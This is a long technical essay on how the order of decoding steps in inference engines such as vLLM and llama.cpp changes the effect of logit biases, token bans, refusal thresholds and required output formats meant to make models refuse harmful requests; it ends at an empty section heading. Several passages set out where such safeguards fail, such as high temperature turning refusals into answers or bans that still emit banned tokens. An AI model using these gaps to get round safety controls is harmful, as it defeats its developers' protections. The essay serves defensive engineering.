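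The order of the steps is even easier to lose. The tool that converts a model to GGUF automatically copies recommended settings from `generation_config.json`, but that file has no field for the order. NobodyWho, which develops its own inference engine, complained about this in *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* in May 2026. It welcomed a GGUF field that does record the order, but found that many files omit it, leaving llama.cpp to use its default order. A laboratory can therefore choose a temperature and top-p by testing them in one order, and users of the converted model may run them in another.

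If a file contains the field, its order replaces llama.cpp's default unless the user has set their own. Two copies of the same weights can then have different pipelines, depending on who converted them.

According to llama.cpp's *preset.md*, model publishers can also supply settings by including a `preset.ini` file in a Hugging Face repository. The document's example sets temperature to 0.5, top-k to 20 and top-p to 0.95. llama.cpp reads the file when a user loads the model directly from Hugging Face, so loading a downloaded copy could give different settings.

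Bugs can also change which settings apply. Two later fixes to llama.cpp are titled "fix model params not propagated", one for *llama-server*, merged in April (taronaeo, 2026), and one for *llama-cli*, merged in June (therealkenc, 2026). The titles suggest that these programs had failed to pass on some of the settings stored with a model. Users can avoid most of this uncertainty by specifying every setting and the order in the command, since those values take priority.

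### Transformers and mistral.rs

Transformers doesn't let users choose the order through its generation settings. The reviewer of Teo's change noted that the library's order is hard-coded, and suggested that llama.cpp follow that order whenever it uses settings copied from `generation_config.json`. The reviewer then doubted that engines could ever share one pipeline, because they don't all support the same samplers.

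According to its documentation page *Sampling parameters*, the Rust-based engine mistral.rs applies temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, and then all the penalties. Applying the penalties last changes their effect in two ways.

The first concerns their strength. Let $c$ be the amount that a presence penalty subtracts. The final score of a penalized token is

$$\frac{z_v - c}{T} \quad\text{if the penalty comes first,}\qquad \frac{z_v}{T} - c \quad\text{if temperature comes first.}$$

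At a temperature of 0.5, a penalty of 1 lowers the final score by 2 in vLLM and llama.cpp, but only by 1 in mistral.rs. Above a temperature of 1, the penalty is stronger in mistral.rs than in the other two.

The second is that penalties applied after truncation can't add tokens to the candidate set. Suppose the same five logits occur in the middle of an answer that already contains "Sure", with a temperature of 1, top-p 0.9 and a presence penalty of 2. In vLLM and llama.cpp, the penalty lowers the logit for "Sure" from 3.40 to 1.40 before truncation. This gives the other tokens a larger share of the probability, so top-p keeps four tokens to reach 0.9, and the model picks "I" 10.8% of the time. In mistral.rs, top-p removes "I" before the penalty is applied, so the model never picks it.

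A llama.cpp user can cause the same problem while trying to save time. Ewerlof recommends placing top-k early so that later samplers process about 40 tokens instead of 128,000 or more. If the user moves top-k ahead of the penalties, the penalties can only reweight those 40. Ewerlof describes an extreme case in which truncation leaves 10 tokens and penalties then apply to eight of them, leaving two poor options.

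### SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

NVIDIA's *Sampling* lists temperature, top-k, top-p, banned words, penalties and logits processors among the features of TensorRT-LLM, the company's serving engine, but such a list doesn't establish the order in which they run. Developers need to know the order because the same penalty has a different strength before temperature than after it.

Custom processors can also change when temperature takes effect. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, a framework that runs serving engines across many machines, uses temperature as its example of a custom processor for TensorRT-LLM. Temperature then takes effect wherever the engine runs custom processors. If the request also sets the built-in temperature, the engine divides the logits by both values, so two settings of 0.5 act like a single temperature of 0.25.

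In SGLang, another open-source engine, a custom processor requires the launch option `--enable-custom-logit-processor`. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes a test in which Dynamo turns on this option and attaches a processor that forces the model to answer "Hello world!".

The page limits the test to deployments in which the same worker reads the prompt and writes the answer. Large services often split these jobs between two workers, and the one that reads the prompt also emits the first token of the answer. If the custom processor ran only on the second worker, it would miss that token. A processor meant to make the model open with "Sorry" would then start one token too late.

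### Hosted APIs

Customers of a hosted API can't read the code that runs the model, so they depend on its documentation, which may not fully specify the order. For example, OpenAI's documentation describes logit bias as applied "prior to sampling" but doesn't specify where it falls among the decoding steps.

Customers can work out part of the order from an API's outputs. Suppose they could send the five-token example at a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.5, which normally keeps only "Sure", and add a bias of 3 to "Sorry". If the API applies the bias before top-p, both tokens survive and "Sorry" opens about 40% of the answers. If it applies the bias after top-p, "Sorry" never appears. A few dozen requests would distinguish the two orders, although the provider could later change the order without updating the documentation.

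### The orders side by side

| Engine | Order of steps | Temperature | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM (V1 sampler) | Allowed tokens → banned words → minimum length and logit bias → penalties → reasoning limit → greedy choice → temperature → min-p → top-k and top-p → draw | Before truncation | Before temperature and truncation |
| llama.cpp, default (August 2026) | Logit bias → penalties → DRY → top-nσ → top-k → locally typical → top-p → min-p → XTC → temperature → draw | After truncation | Before temperature and truncation |
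| llama.cpp with Mirostat (build 7593) | Logit bias → temperature → Mirostat, which also makes the draw | Before truncation | None |
| mistral.rs | Temperature → top-k → top-p or min-p → penalties → draw | Before truncation | After temperature and truncation |

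## Raising the probability of a refusal with logit bias

A developer who wants a model to refuse more often can add a positive bias to the logits of tokens that begin refusals. The effect of the bias depends on whether the engine adds it before or after dividing the logits by the temperature. vLLM and llama.cpp apply their built-in bias before the division, but a custom processor in vLLM can run after it.

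### How temperature rescales a bias

The effect is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a token comes next divided by the probability that it doesn't. At temperature $T$, the odds of token $v$ are

$$O_T(v) = \frac{P_T(v)}{1 - P_T(v)} = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u \ne v} e^{z_u/T}}.$$

A bias $b$ on $v$ changes only the numerator. If the engine adds it before temperature, the numerator becomes $e^{(z_v + b)/T}$. If the engine adds it after, the numerator becomes $e^{z_v/T + b}$. The new odds are therefore

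$$e^{b/T}\, O_T(v) \quad\text{(bias first)}, \qquad e^{b}\, O_T(v) \quad\text{(temperature first)}.$$

In the five-token example with no truncation, "I" has odds of 0.0059 at a temperature of 0.5. Adding a bias of 3 to its logit before temperature scaling multiplies those odds by $e^6$, about 403, which gives odds of 2.37 and a probability of 70%. Adding the same bias after temperature scaling multiplies them by only $e^3$, about 20, which gives a probability of 10.5%. At a temperature of 2, adding the bias first has the weaker effect, because it multiplies the odds by only $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5.

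| Temperature | "I" with no bias | Bias of 3 before temperature | Bias of 3 after temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 70% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 37% | 73% |

The logit of "I" is 2.48 below that of "Sure", so under greedy decoding only a bias larger than 2.48 changes the output, and it makes the model open with "I" every time. A bias applied after the greedy choice has no effect at any size.

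Adding a bias of $b$ before temperature is equivalent to adding $b/T$ after it, so a developer who knows the temperature can convert between the two orders. This is harder when customers choose the temperature for each request. A fixed bias of 3 before temperature multiplies the odds of the biased token by 403 at $T = 0.5$ and by 4.5 at $T = 2$.

High temperatures matter most for models that usually refuse, because flattening the distribution takes probability away from the refusal. *SDialog* (2025), a paper about a software toolkit for dialogue research, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token of its answers to harmful requests. If a single complying token held the other 0.05, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "I" to 0.81. Restoring it to 0.95 would take a bias of 2.94 if added before temperature scaling, or 1.47 if added after.

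In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss on seven models and 2,650 prompts. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. Some of the rest may have been garbled text, so a more informative figure is the share of these prompts that produced at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, which ranged from 14.5% to 38.2% depending on the model.

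Their remedy decides whether to refuse before temperature has any effect. The system starts a greedy answer and compares it with a list of known refusal openings after each token. If the answer keeps matching, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise the system discards the greedy text and samples normally. This kept 98.3% of the refusals and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for other requests. Unlike a logit bias, this method can't make a model refuse something it would answer under greedy decoding. In the five-token example, the greedy token is "Sure", so the system would go straight to ordinary sampling.

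### Biasing before or after truncation

With top-p 0.9 and a temperature of 1, adding a bias of 3 to the logit of "I" before top-p runs makes "I" the most likely token. Top-p then keeps "I", "Sure" and "Here", and the model opens with "I" 54% of the time. If top-p runs before the bias is added, it removes "I", and no finite bias can restore it.

Even in the favourable order, truncation changes how the model responds to the size of the bias:

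| Bias on "I" | No truncation | Bias, then top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.9, then bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 54% | 0% |
| 5.2 | 91% | 100% | 0% |

A bias below 0.47 has no effect, because "I" still ranks behind "To" and top-p reaches its threshold before including "I". Just above 0.47, "I" overtakes "To" and replaces it in the candidate set, so the chance of a refusal jumps from zero to almost 9%. A bias above 5.14 gives "I" more than 90% of the probability. Top-p then discards every complying token, and the model always opens with "I".

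Min-p has the same two dead zones, with different boundaries. At a base value of 0.1, it keeps tokens whose logits are within 2.30 of the highest. It therefore keeps "I" once the bias on that token reaches 0.18, and removes "Sure" once the bias exceeds 4.78.

A developer who tests a few small values might see no refusals and conclude that the bias isn't working, even though the next larger value would have a visible effect. The boundaries also change with the prompt because they depend on the logits of the competing tokens.

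### Bias and repetition penalties

A repetition penalty $r$, which divides positive logits by $r$, multiplies negative ones by $r$ so that they fall too. For a token with a logit of 2, a bias of 3 and a penalty of 1.2, the two orders give

$$\frac{2 + 3}{1.2} = 4.17 \quad\text{(bias first)}, \qquad \frac{2}{1.2} + 3 = 4.67 \quad\text{(penalty first)}.$$

The gap is $b(1 - 1/r)$, or 0.5 here, for any positive logit. At a temperature of 1, applying the penalty first makes the token's odds 1.65 times as high as applying the bias first.

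Negative logits can reverse the result. If the token's logit starts at −4, biasing first gives −1 and then −1.2, while penalizing first gives −4.8 and then −1.8, so biasing first now leaves the token with the higher score. This dependence on sign is awkward because the sign of a logit has no meaning of its own. If one model's logits were all 10 higher than another's, both models would assign identical probabilities to every token, but the same bias and penalty would affect them differently.

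A repetition penalty affects the first token of a refusal only if the engine also counts tokens in the prompt. In that case, a system prompt that quotes a refusal could weaken the bias before the answer begins. The penalty and the bias interact more often later in the answer. The built-in processor in vLLM adds the same bias at every step, so a bias meant for the opening also raises the probability of "I" in the middle of sentences. With a bias of 3, a token with a 0.1% chance at each position would rise to about 2%. Over 200 tokens, it would appear about four times on average instead of once in every five answers. A repetition penalty would limit this, but a custom processor that stops adding the bias after the first few tokens would avoid it.

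### Choosing the tokens

Which tokens to bias depends on the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). For Qwen3-8B, the tokens also had to include "As", because some refusals begin "As a language model".

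Other researchers use longer lists. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "sorry" and "cannot", to measure refusal in several models, and compares them with tokens such as "Sure", "Here" and "To".

If the engine gives every token on the list the same bias, the formula for a single token also holds for the whole group. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) measures a model's tendency to refuse by the log-odds of its refusal tokens,

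$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}},$$

where $P_{\text{refusal}}$ is their combined probability. A shared bias raises this number by exactly $b/T$ if the engine adds it before temperature and by $b$ if it adds it after, as long as no truncation intervenes. In the example, "I" and "Sorry" together start at 7%, and a bias of 3 on both at a temperature of 1 raises them to 60%.

A fixed list can also miss refusals that other interventions have reworded. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, suppressed features linked to harmful requests in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Some outputs changed from "I cannot provide instructions..." to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request...". A bias toward "I" would make such a warning less likely by raising the probability of a competing first token.

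### The same bias on harmless requests

A fixed bias multiplies the odds of a refusal opening by the same factor whether the request is harmful or not. If "I" has a 1% chance of being the first token of the answer to a harmless question, a bias of 3 at a temperature of 1 raises that chance to 17%. Some answers that start with "I" would still be helpful, but others would be needless refusals.

Safety training can leave a similar bias in the model itself. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) compared the logits of a 7-billion-parameter model before and after safety training, using 500 prompts and partial answers made of random tokens. Although these contained nothing to refuse, the logits of tokens that begin refusals rose much more than those of other tokens. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples whose answers began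 with negative words didn't prevent this.

Their method averages the difference at each of the first 20 positions and subtracts it during generation. If $f_i$ stands for the logits of the safety-trained model at position $i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ for the average difference there, the model samples from

$$\text{softmax}(f_i - \mathbf{b}_i).$$

GPT-4 compared the model's answers to harmless prompts with a baseline model's. The correction raised the model's win rate from 0.59 to 0.67, and its safety scores stayed high. The gain in helpfulness was smaller than the drop in refusal phrases because some answers no longer included "I'm sorry" but were still unhelpful.

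Although the formula contains no temperature, it matters whether $\mathbf{b}_i$ is subtracted before or after temperature is applied. Tran and colleagues measured the excess in raw logits, so temperature rescales it. Subtracting $\mathbf{b}_i$ before temperature cancels the excess completely, while subtracting it afterwards leaves $\mathbf{b}_i(1/T - 1)$. At a temperature of 0.5, half of the rescaled excess remains. At 2, the subtraction removes more than the rescaled excess and makes refusals less likely than intended.

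*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) raises the probability of a refusal for some requests and lowers it for others. The method compares the model's next-token distribution with the one the model produces under an extreme system prompt, and uses the difference to identify refusal tokens. It adds this difference to raise refusals or subtracts it to lower them, depending on how far the two distributions agree and how confident the model is.

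### Learning a bias from examples

Developers usually set a logit bias by hand, for a few tokens. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, instead learned a value for every token in the vocabulary, without access to the model's weights. They generated many answers, scored each one, and estimated how good answers tend to be when a given token appears in them:

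$$\hat{Z}(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{y_j = y\}\, e^{r_j/\tau}}{\pi_0(y \mid \text{context}_j)}.$$

The sum runs over $M$ sampled positions, where $y_j$ is the token at position $j$, $r_j$ is the score of the answer that contains it, $\tau$ controls how strongly scores affect the sum, and $\pi_0$ is the model's original probability for the token. Dividing by that probability keeps tokens from getting a high $\hat{Z}(y)$ merely because they are common. The bias for each token is the logarithm of $\hat{Z}(y)$ plus a small constant, shifted so that the biases average to zero.

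When trained to favor correct answers, the bias raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30.3% to 33.1% on 5,000 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers. When trained to favor short answers, the bias cut the average length of the model's MATH answers from 941 to 864 tokens, while fine-tuning cut it to 466.

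These modest gains fit the paper's theory. The ideal correction at each step depends on the prompt and the text so far, so one fixed vector can reproduce it only if the preferred differences between tokens are the same for every prompt and at every step. This is plausible for formatting and for ending an answer, but much less plausible for refusals, which are right for some requests and wrong for others.

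Cohen and colleagues didn't test the method on safety, but the bias they trained for accuracy made a group of polite, conversational tokens, including "sorry", slightly less likely. A bias vector trained on mathematics could therefore reduce refusals as a side effect, though their results don't show whether it does.

The order of decoding steps affects this method in two ways. First, the theory assumes sampling from the model's logits plus the bias, with no temperature or truncation, but the experiments applied the bias in vLLM under greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a bias changes the chosen token only when it changes which token ranks first. Second, the estimate assumes that every token has some chance of appearing in the sampled answers. If those answers were sampled with top-p, a refusal token that top-p always removed would never appear, so its $\hat{Z}$ would be zero and it would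 get the lowest bias in the vocabulary, even if answers starting with it would have been good.

### Refusal tokens and thresholds

Jain and colleagues introduced refusal tokens in December 2024 so that developers could adjust a model's refusal rate after training. As *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes the method, developers add a special [refuse] token to the start of refusals in the training data. The model learns to produce this token first when a refusal is appropriate, so the token's probability measures how likely the model is to refuse. At run time, developers can force the token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold they choose. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals.

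Unlike "I", the special token has no other use, and its probability depends on the request. Jain and colleagues found that training with it improved the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken refusals, even without adjusting a threshold. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal let them control each kind independently. They also stressed that training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones helps the model choose correctly between refusing and answering.

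Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the model's internal activations. They fine-tuned models with a refusal token for each category, derived steering vectors from those models, and used a small classifier to decide whether to steer towards or away from refusal. The models refused fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones.

As with a bias, anyone who sets a threshold needs to state where in the pipeline it applies. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and "I" stands in for [refuse] in the five-token example. Its raw probability is 0.05, which is too low to trigger a refusal. A temperature of 2 raises the probability to 0.116, which triggers one. At a temperature of 1, top-p 0.9 reduces it to zero, and the model answers.

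The conversion is exact if the model's only options for the first token are [refuse] and a matching [respond] token. On raw probabilities, a threshold of 0.1 then makes the same choices as greedy decoding with a bias of $\ln 9$, or 2.20, on [refuse]. If the system reads the probability after temperature, a threshold $t$ requires raw odds of at least

$$\left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{T}.$$

A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a raw probability of 25% at a temperature of 0.5, but only 1.2% at a temperature of 2. A user who lowers the temperature to get more predictable answers would also make the model refuse less often.

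Top-p limits how low the refusal threshold can effectively be. With top-p 0.9 at a temperature of 1, truncation removes [refuse] whenever [respond] has a probability of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.02 or 0.05 behaves exactly like one of 0.1. A cautious developer would choose those lower values for a high-risk service, but they work as intended only if the system reads the probability of [refuse] before truncation.

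## Banned-token lists and required output formats

Developers use bans, which set a token's logit to minus infinity, to keep particular words out of answers. Engines use the same operation to force answers into a structured format such as JSON. A ban has the same effect whether it is applied before or after temperature. In the five-token example, at a temperature of 2 with no truncation, banning "Sure" raises the chance of a refusal from 19% to 32% in either order. But when a ban is combined with truncation, their order can change the result.

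### Banning before or after truncation

At a temperature of 1, banning "Sure" first leaves "Here", "To", "I" and "Sorry" with 62.5%, 20%, 12.5% and 5% of the probability. Top-p 0.9 then keeps "Here", "To" and "I", and the model opens with a refusal 13% of the time. If top-p runs first, it keeps "Sure", "Here" and "To". The ban then removes "Sure", leaving only "Here" and "To", so the model never opens with a refusal.

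| Banned tokens | Truncation | Ban first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | Top-p 0.9 | "Here", "To", "I" (13% refusals) | "Here", "To" (0%) |
| "Sure" | Top-k 3 | "Here", "To", "I" (13%) | "Here", "To" (0%) |
| "Sure" | Min-p 0.1 | "Here", "To", "I" (13%) | "Here", "To" (0%) |
| "Sure" | Top-p 0.5 | "Here" (0%) | No candidates |
| "Sure", "Here", "To" | Top-p 0.9 | "I", "Sorry" (100%) | No candidates |

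Applying top-k before or after temperature gives the same result. The order of top-k and a ban can matter, because banning a token moves every token below it up the ranking. The order of min-p and a ban matters only if the ban removes the most likely token, because min-p's cutoff depends on that token's probability.

Top-p can go either way. Let $m$ be the total probability of the banned tokens. If the ban comes first, top-p keeps the most likely of the other tokens until their original probabilities add up to

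$$p(1 - m).$$

If top-p comes before the ban and all the banned tokens are in its candidate set, the allowed tokens only have to reach a total probability of $p - m$, where $m$ is the total probability of the banned tokens. This is less than they have to reach when the ban comes first. In the example, the allowed tokens have to reach 0.36 if the ban comes first and 0.30 if top-p does. "Here" and "To" add up to 0.33, so "I" is needed only when the ban comes first.

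Banning unlikely tokens before applying top-p can leave fewer tokens to sample from than banning them afterward. Suppose a developer wants fewer needless refusals and bans "I" and "Sorry", both of which are unlikely for a given prompt. After the ban, "Sure" and "Here" hold 91% of the remaining probability, which is enough to meet the top-p threshold, so top-p drops "To". It keeps "To" if it runs before the ban.

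vLLM and llama.cpp both run their built-in bans before truncation. The other order can occur in custom decoding code, including programs that build their own sampler chain from llama.cpp's library.

### When no candidate is left

With top-p 0.5, "Sure" is the only candidate, so banning it after truncation leaves no token to sample. The last row of the table is more worrying for safety, because a developer who wants to guarantee a refusal might well ban every complying token. If top-p has already removed the refusal tokens, that ban leaves no candidates.

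In llama.cpp, the effect of a ban applied after truncation depends on how many tokens remain. Truncation removes tokens from the candidate list, whereas a ban keeps the token on the list and sets its logit to minus infinity. If only one candidate remains, the final draw returns it regardless of its logit. If top-p 0.5 left only "Sure", a later ban on that token would therefore not stop the model from opening with it.

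If several candidates remain and all of them are banned, the softmax subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity and produces invalid numbers. The running total used to draw a token then never reaches its target, so the code falls back to the last token on the list. In a comment beside that line, the programmer writes that they don't think this can happen. In the example with three banned tokens, the model would open with "To", although a debug build would stop instead of using the fallback. llama.cpp also stops if the list is empty, but a ban alone doesn't empty it.

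In vLLM, top-k and top-p are the last steps before a token is sampled, so no ban can come after them. Earlier settings can still conflict and leave no permitted token, for instance if a request allows only two tokens and bans both. vLLM returns an error if the list of allowed tokens is empty, but its validation code doesn't compare that list with the banned words.

For greedy requests, vLLM picks the token with the highest logit, even if every logit is minus infinity. For sampled requests, vLLM's PyTorch code computes the softmax, divides each probability by random noise and picks the token with the largest result. If every logit is minus infinity, the softmax produces invalid numbers, but PyTorch still returns a token position, typically the first. In both cases, the engine can output a banned token without reporting an error. On some hardware, vLLM uses other libraries to sample, and these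 may behave differently.

### Why a bias of −100 isn't quite a ban

Many APIs have no separate setting for bans, so developers ban a token by giving it a logit bias of −100, the lowest value that OpenAI's API accepts. vLLM enforces the same limits when it converts an API request into sampling settings, so if a user asks for −1,000 or minus infinity, it applies −100.

Unlike a true ban, a finite bias has an effect that depends on temperature. At a temperature of 1, a bias of −100 multiplies a token's odds by about $10^{-44}$. At a temperature of 2, with the bias added before temperature scaling, the factor is about $10^{-22}$. Both are effectively zero, so at ordinary temperatures the difference matters only for smaller biases. A bias of −5 cuts the probability of "Sure" from 60% to 1% at a temperature of 1, but leaves it at 5.2% at a temperature of 2.

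Even a bias of −100 fails if no unbanned token remains, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If top-p 0.5 has left only "Sure", its probability is 1 with any finite bias. If two candidates remain and both have a bias of −100, the biases cancel and the relative probabilities of the two tokens don't change. The engine always has a valid distribution to draw from, but it may draw a token the developer meant to exclude.

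Some services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. vLLM's settings code rejects requests that combine speculative decoding with a logit bias, but it has no such check for banned words.

### Banned phrases

A phrase usually spans several tokens, and banning each of them everywhere would block many harmless words. vLLM's `bad_words` setting instead bans only the last token of a phrase, and only when the text so far ends with the phrase's earlier tokens. 22quinn (2025), a contributor to vLLM, tested the setting with the prompt "Hello, my name is" when adding it to the current engine. Without a ban, a small model described a student "at the University of California". With "at the" banned, it still wrote "at", but continued with "a private school".

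The same approach does little to change how an answer begins. Suppose the list bans "Sure, here", which opens many compliant answers. The ban doesn't restrict the first token, so "Sure" keeps its 60% probability and the refusal tokens keep their 7%. The ban takes effect only after the model has written "Sure" and the comma, when a refusal is already less likely.

The order of the ban and truncation matters most at the last token of a banned phrase, because the earlier tokens often make it almost certain. If that last token is "here" and has a probability of 0.97, top-p 0.9 leaves it as the only candidate, and a ban after truncation leaves none. If the ban comes first, the next token has to come from those that originally shared the other 3% of the probability, some of which may be poor continuations.

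Banning the first token of the phrase avoids this problem but affects other text. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would also block every other word that begins with that token.

A model can often produce the same text with different tokens, so a token-based list can fail whatever the order of the decoding steps. vLLM converts each banned phrase into tokens as written and again with a space in front, but it doesn't add versions with other capitalization. It also drops the version with a space if its token count differs from that of the original. A word that takes two tokens at the start of a text but one after a space would therefore be banned at the start and allowed after a space, where words appear far more often.

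One vLLM developer who reviewed 22quinn's change confirmed that a banned string could still appear through another sequence of tokens. Another argued that banning only the last token was "not useful at all" and that banning a whole string would require the engine to hold back tokens and undo them. The reviewers merged the change anyway because they wanted the feature in the new engine soon and could improve it later.

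Even perfect string matching wouldn't stop a model from rewording. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 machine translation study by Jon and colleagues, in which models got around bans by using small spelling changes and closely related word forms.

### Required formats

A grammar mask bans every token that would break a required format. After each token, the engine updates the mask using a finite-state machine (a set of states with rules for moving between them) that tracks the output's position in the format. At the start of a JSON object, for example, only tokens that begin with an opening brace or permitted white space may be valid.

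vLLM applies the mask between the model's computation and the sampler, according to *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive*, a guide to the engine's code. The mask therefore comes before all the bans, biases and truncation rules in the sampler. This order prevents truncation from discarding every valid token before the engine checks the format.

A required output format can make an ordinary refusal impossible. If an answer has to start with a brace, the format's token mask removes "I" and "Sorry", and no later logit bias can restore them. Suppose the model gives refusals 97% of the probability and an opening brace 0.1%. If the brace is the only valid token, the mask raises its probability to 100%. The model could still refuse inside a text field, but not if the format contains only numbers or a fixed set of choices.

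A developer can keep a required output format from preventing refusals by including a refusal among the permitted outputs, or by applying the format to only part of the answer. Red Hat (2025), a software company that works on vLLM, describes a feature called structural tags, which lets the model write freely, switch to a fixed format to call an external tool, and then return to ordinary text. The model can then refuse before it starts the call.

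A required format can also conflict with a ban even when the banned token is harmless. If a JSON object is complete after 30 tokens and the user has set vLLM's minimum length to 50, the format may allow only an end token while the length setting bans it. Every logit is then minus infinity, and the engine may select a token that breaks the format.

vLLM checks each chosen token against the format again before moving to the next state. If the token doesn't fit, vLLM logs "Failed to advance FSM", where FSM stands for finite-state machine. At one time, this could leave a user waiting indefinitely. atbe (2025), in *Fix streaming requests hanging when structured output FSM fails to advance*, traced the problem to the scheduler, which ignored the failed check and didn't end the request.

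In a later bug report, *tool_choice*, vLLM 0.24.0 ended such requests with an internal server error. The user had required GLM-5.2 to call a tool, and the format checker rejected some of the model's tokens. According to the report, the cause was special tokens that the model normally produces, not a conflict with a ban, but the error still shows how the engine handles an invalid token once the check catches it.

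### Drawing first and checking the format afterwards

llama.cpp uses a different order by default. It first runs the whole sampler chain without the format and draws a token. If the token fits, the engine keeps it. If not, the engine restores the original logits, masks every invalid token, runs the chain again and makes a second draw. The reason is speed, since checking one token is much cheaper than checking the whole vocabulary. ggerganov, llama.cpp's lead developer, restored this method after underestimating how slow the format check was and how many people used it.

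Without truncation, both methods give the same probabilities. With truncation, they can differ. Let $q(v)$ be a token's probability in the first draw and $g(v)$ its probability when the mask comes first. If $A$ is the set of valid tokens, llama.cpp picks a valid token with probability

$$P(v) = q(v) + \Big(1 - \sum_{u \in A} q(u)\Big)\, g(v).$$

The first term covers draws that the format accepts, and the second covers redraws.

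Suppose a format rules out "Sure" but allows the other four tokens, with top-p 0.9 and a temperature of 1. Masking first has the same effect as banning "Sure" first, so the model opens with "I" 13.2% of the time. With llama.cpp's method, the first draw can't produce "I", because top-p has removed it. The first draw picks "Sure" 64.5% of the time, which triggers the second attempt. That attempt produces "I" 13.2% of the time, so the model opens with "I" 8.5% of the time overall.

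llama.cpp's result lies between masking before truncation (13.2%) and masking after it (0%). Its second attempt applies the mask first, so it never runs out of candidates just because truncation removed the valid ones. Greedy decoding gives the same token with either method. llama.cpp also has an option to mask first on every step.

The second attempt can still fail if the format requires a token that the user has banned. In that case, the mask and the ban together set every logit to minus infinity. The draw then falls back to the last token on its list, which violates either the ban or the format.

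### Backtracking after a banned phrase

Paech and colleagues built a sampler that lets a banned phrase appear and then goes back to remove it. They designed it for "slop", the stock phrases that make AI writing recognizable, such as "voice barely above a whisper". The sampler scans the text as the model writes. When it finds a banned phrase, it returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

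$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s},$$

where $s$ is a strength from 0 to 1. At full strength, this is equivalent to a logit bias of about −23.

Backtracking solves two problems with vLLM's `bad_words`. It can search the text itself, so it finds a banned phrase however the phrase is split into tokens. It also returns to the point where the phrase began, where better alternatives may exist. Suppose "Sure, here" is banned and every answer that opens with "Sure" begins with that phrase. With min-p 0.1, the model picks "Sure" 64.5% of the time. `bad_words` would leave "Sure" in place, but the full-strength sampler returns to the first token and draws from "Here", "To" and "I", which gives a refusal in 13.2% of these cases. The overall chance of a refusal is again 8.5%, because this procedure also draws first and bans only after a violation.

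At lower strengths, the sampler can let a phrase through, and the order of the steps determines which strengths are too low. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next option, "Mural", has 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so min-p 0.1 removes it and the sampler keeps "Tapestry". A strength of about 0.23 would be enough to keep "Mural" as a candidate. If min-p ran before the reduction, it would remove "Mural" at any strength, leaving "Tapestry" as the only candidate.

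One version of the sampler works with separate engines through an API. It saves the most likely tokens that the engine returns at each position and chooses replacements from that list, which truncates the options before the ban applies. If the API returned only three tokens in the example, the sampler could replace "Sure" with "Here" or "To" but not "I".

Paech and colleagues compared backtracking with token bans (a −100 bias) on Gemma-3-12B, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns and 1,000 creative-writing answers per test. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. Backtracking removed all the banned patterns and scored slightly above the unmodified model's 67.8. With token bans, the score fell to 28 at 8,000 patterns, and the text had severe repetition, spelling mistakes and incoherent passages. A token ban blocks the first token of each phrase, so a long list removes a large part of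 the vocabulary.

The main drawback of backtracking is that it slows generation. It reduced tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The paper describes these as worst cases, because few users would need such long lists. The API version of backtracking wastes more work because it generates text in chunks and checks for banned patterns only after each chunk. Training the model to avoid the phrases removed 83% to 92% of them with almost no loss of quality, and the trained model needs no backtracking.

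These experiments measured writing style, and Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work. Their preferred strength of 0.4 may also be wrong for safety. At that setting, the sampler removed 90% of banned patterns in ordinary writing but allowed them when a user explicitly asked. Allowing a word like "tapestry" on request is sensible, but a safety ban has to hold even when a user asks for the banned text. Such a ban needs full strength and enough alternatives in the candidate set to replace whatever it removes.

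## Decoding guided by a safety classifier or a second model

In guided decoding, a second model rates the candidate tokens each time one is chosen. This can make a refusal more likely for a harmful request without doing the same for a harmless one, which a fixed bias or ban cannot do. The effect of the ratings depends on which decoding steps come before and after them.

### Combining the models

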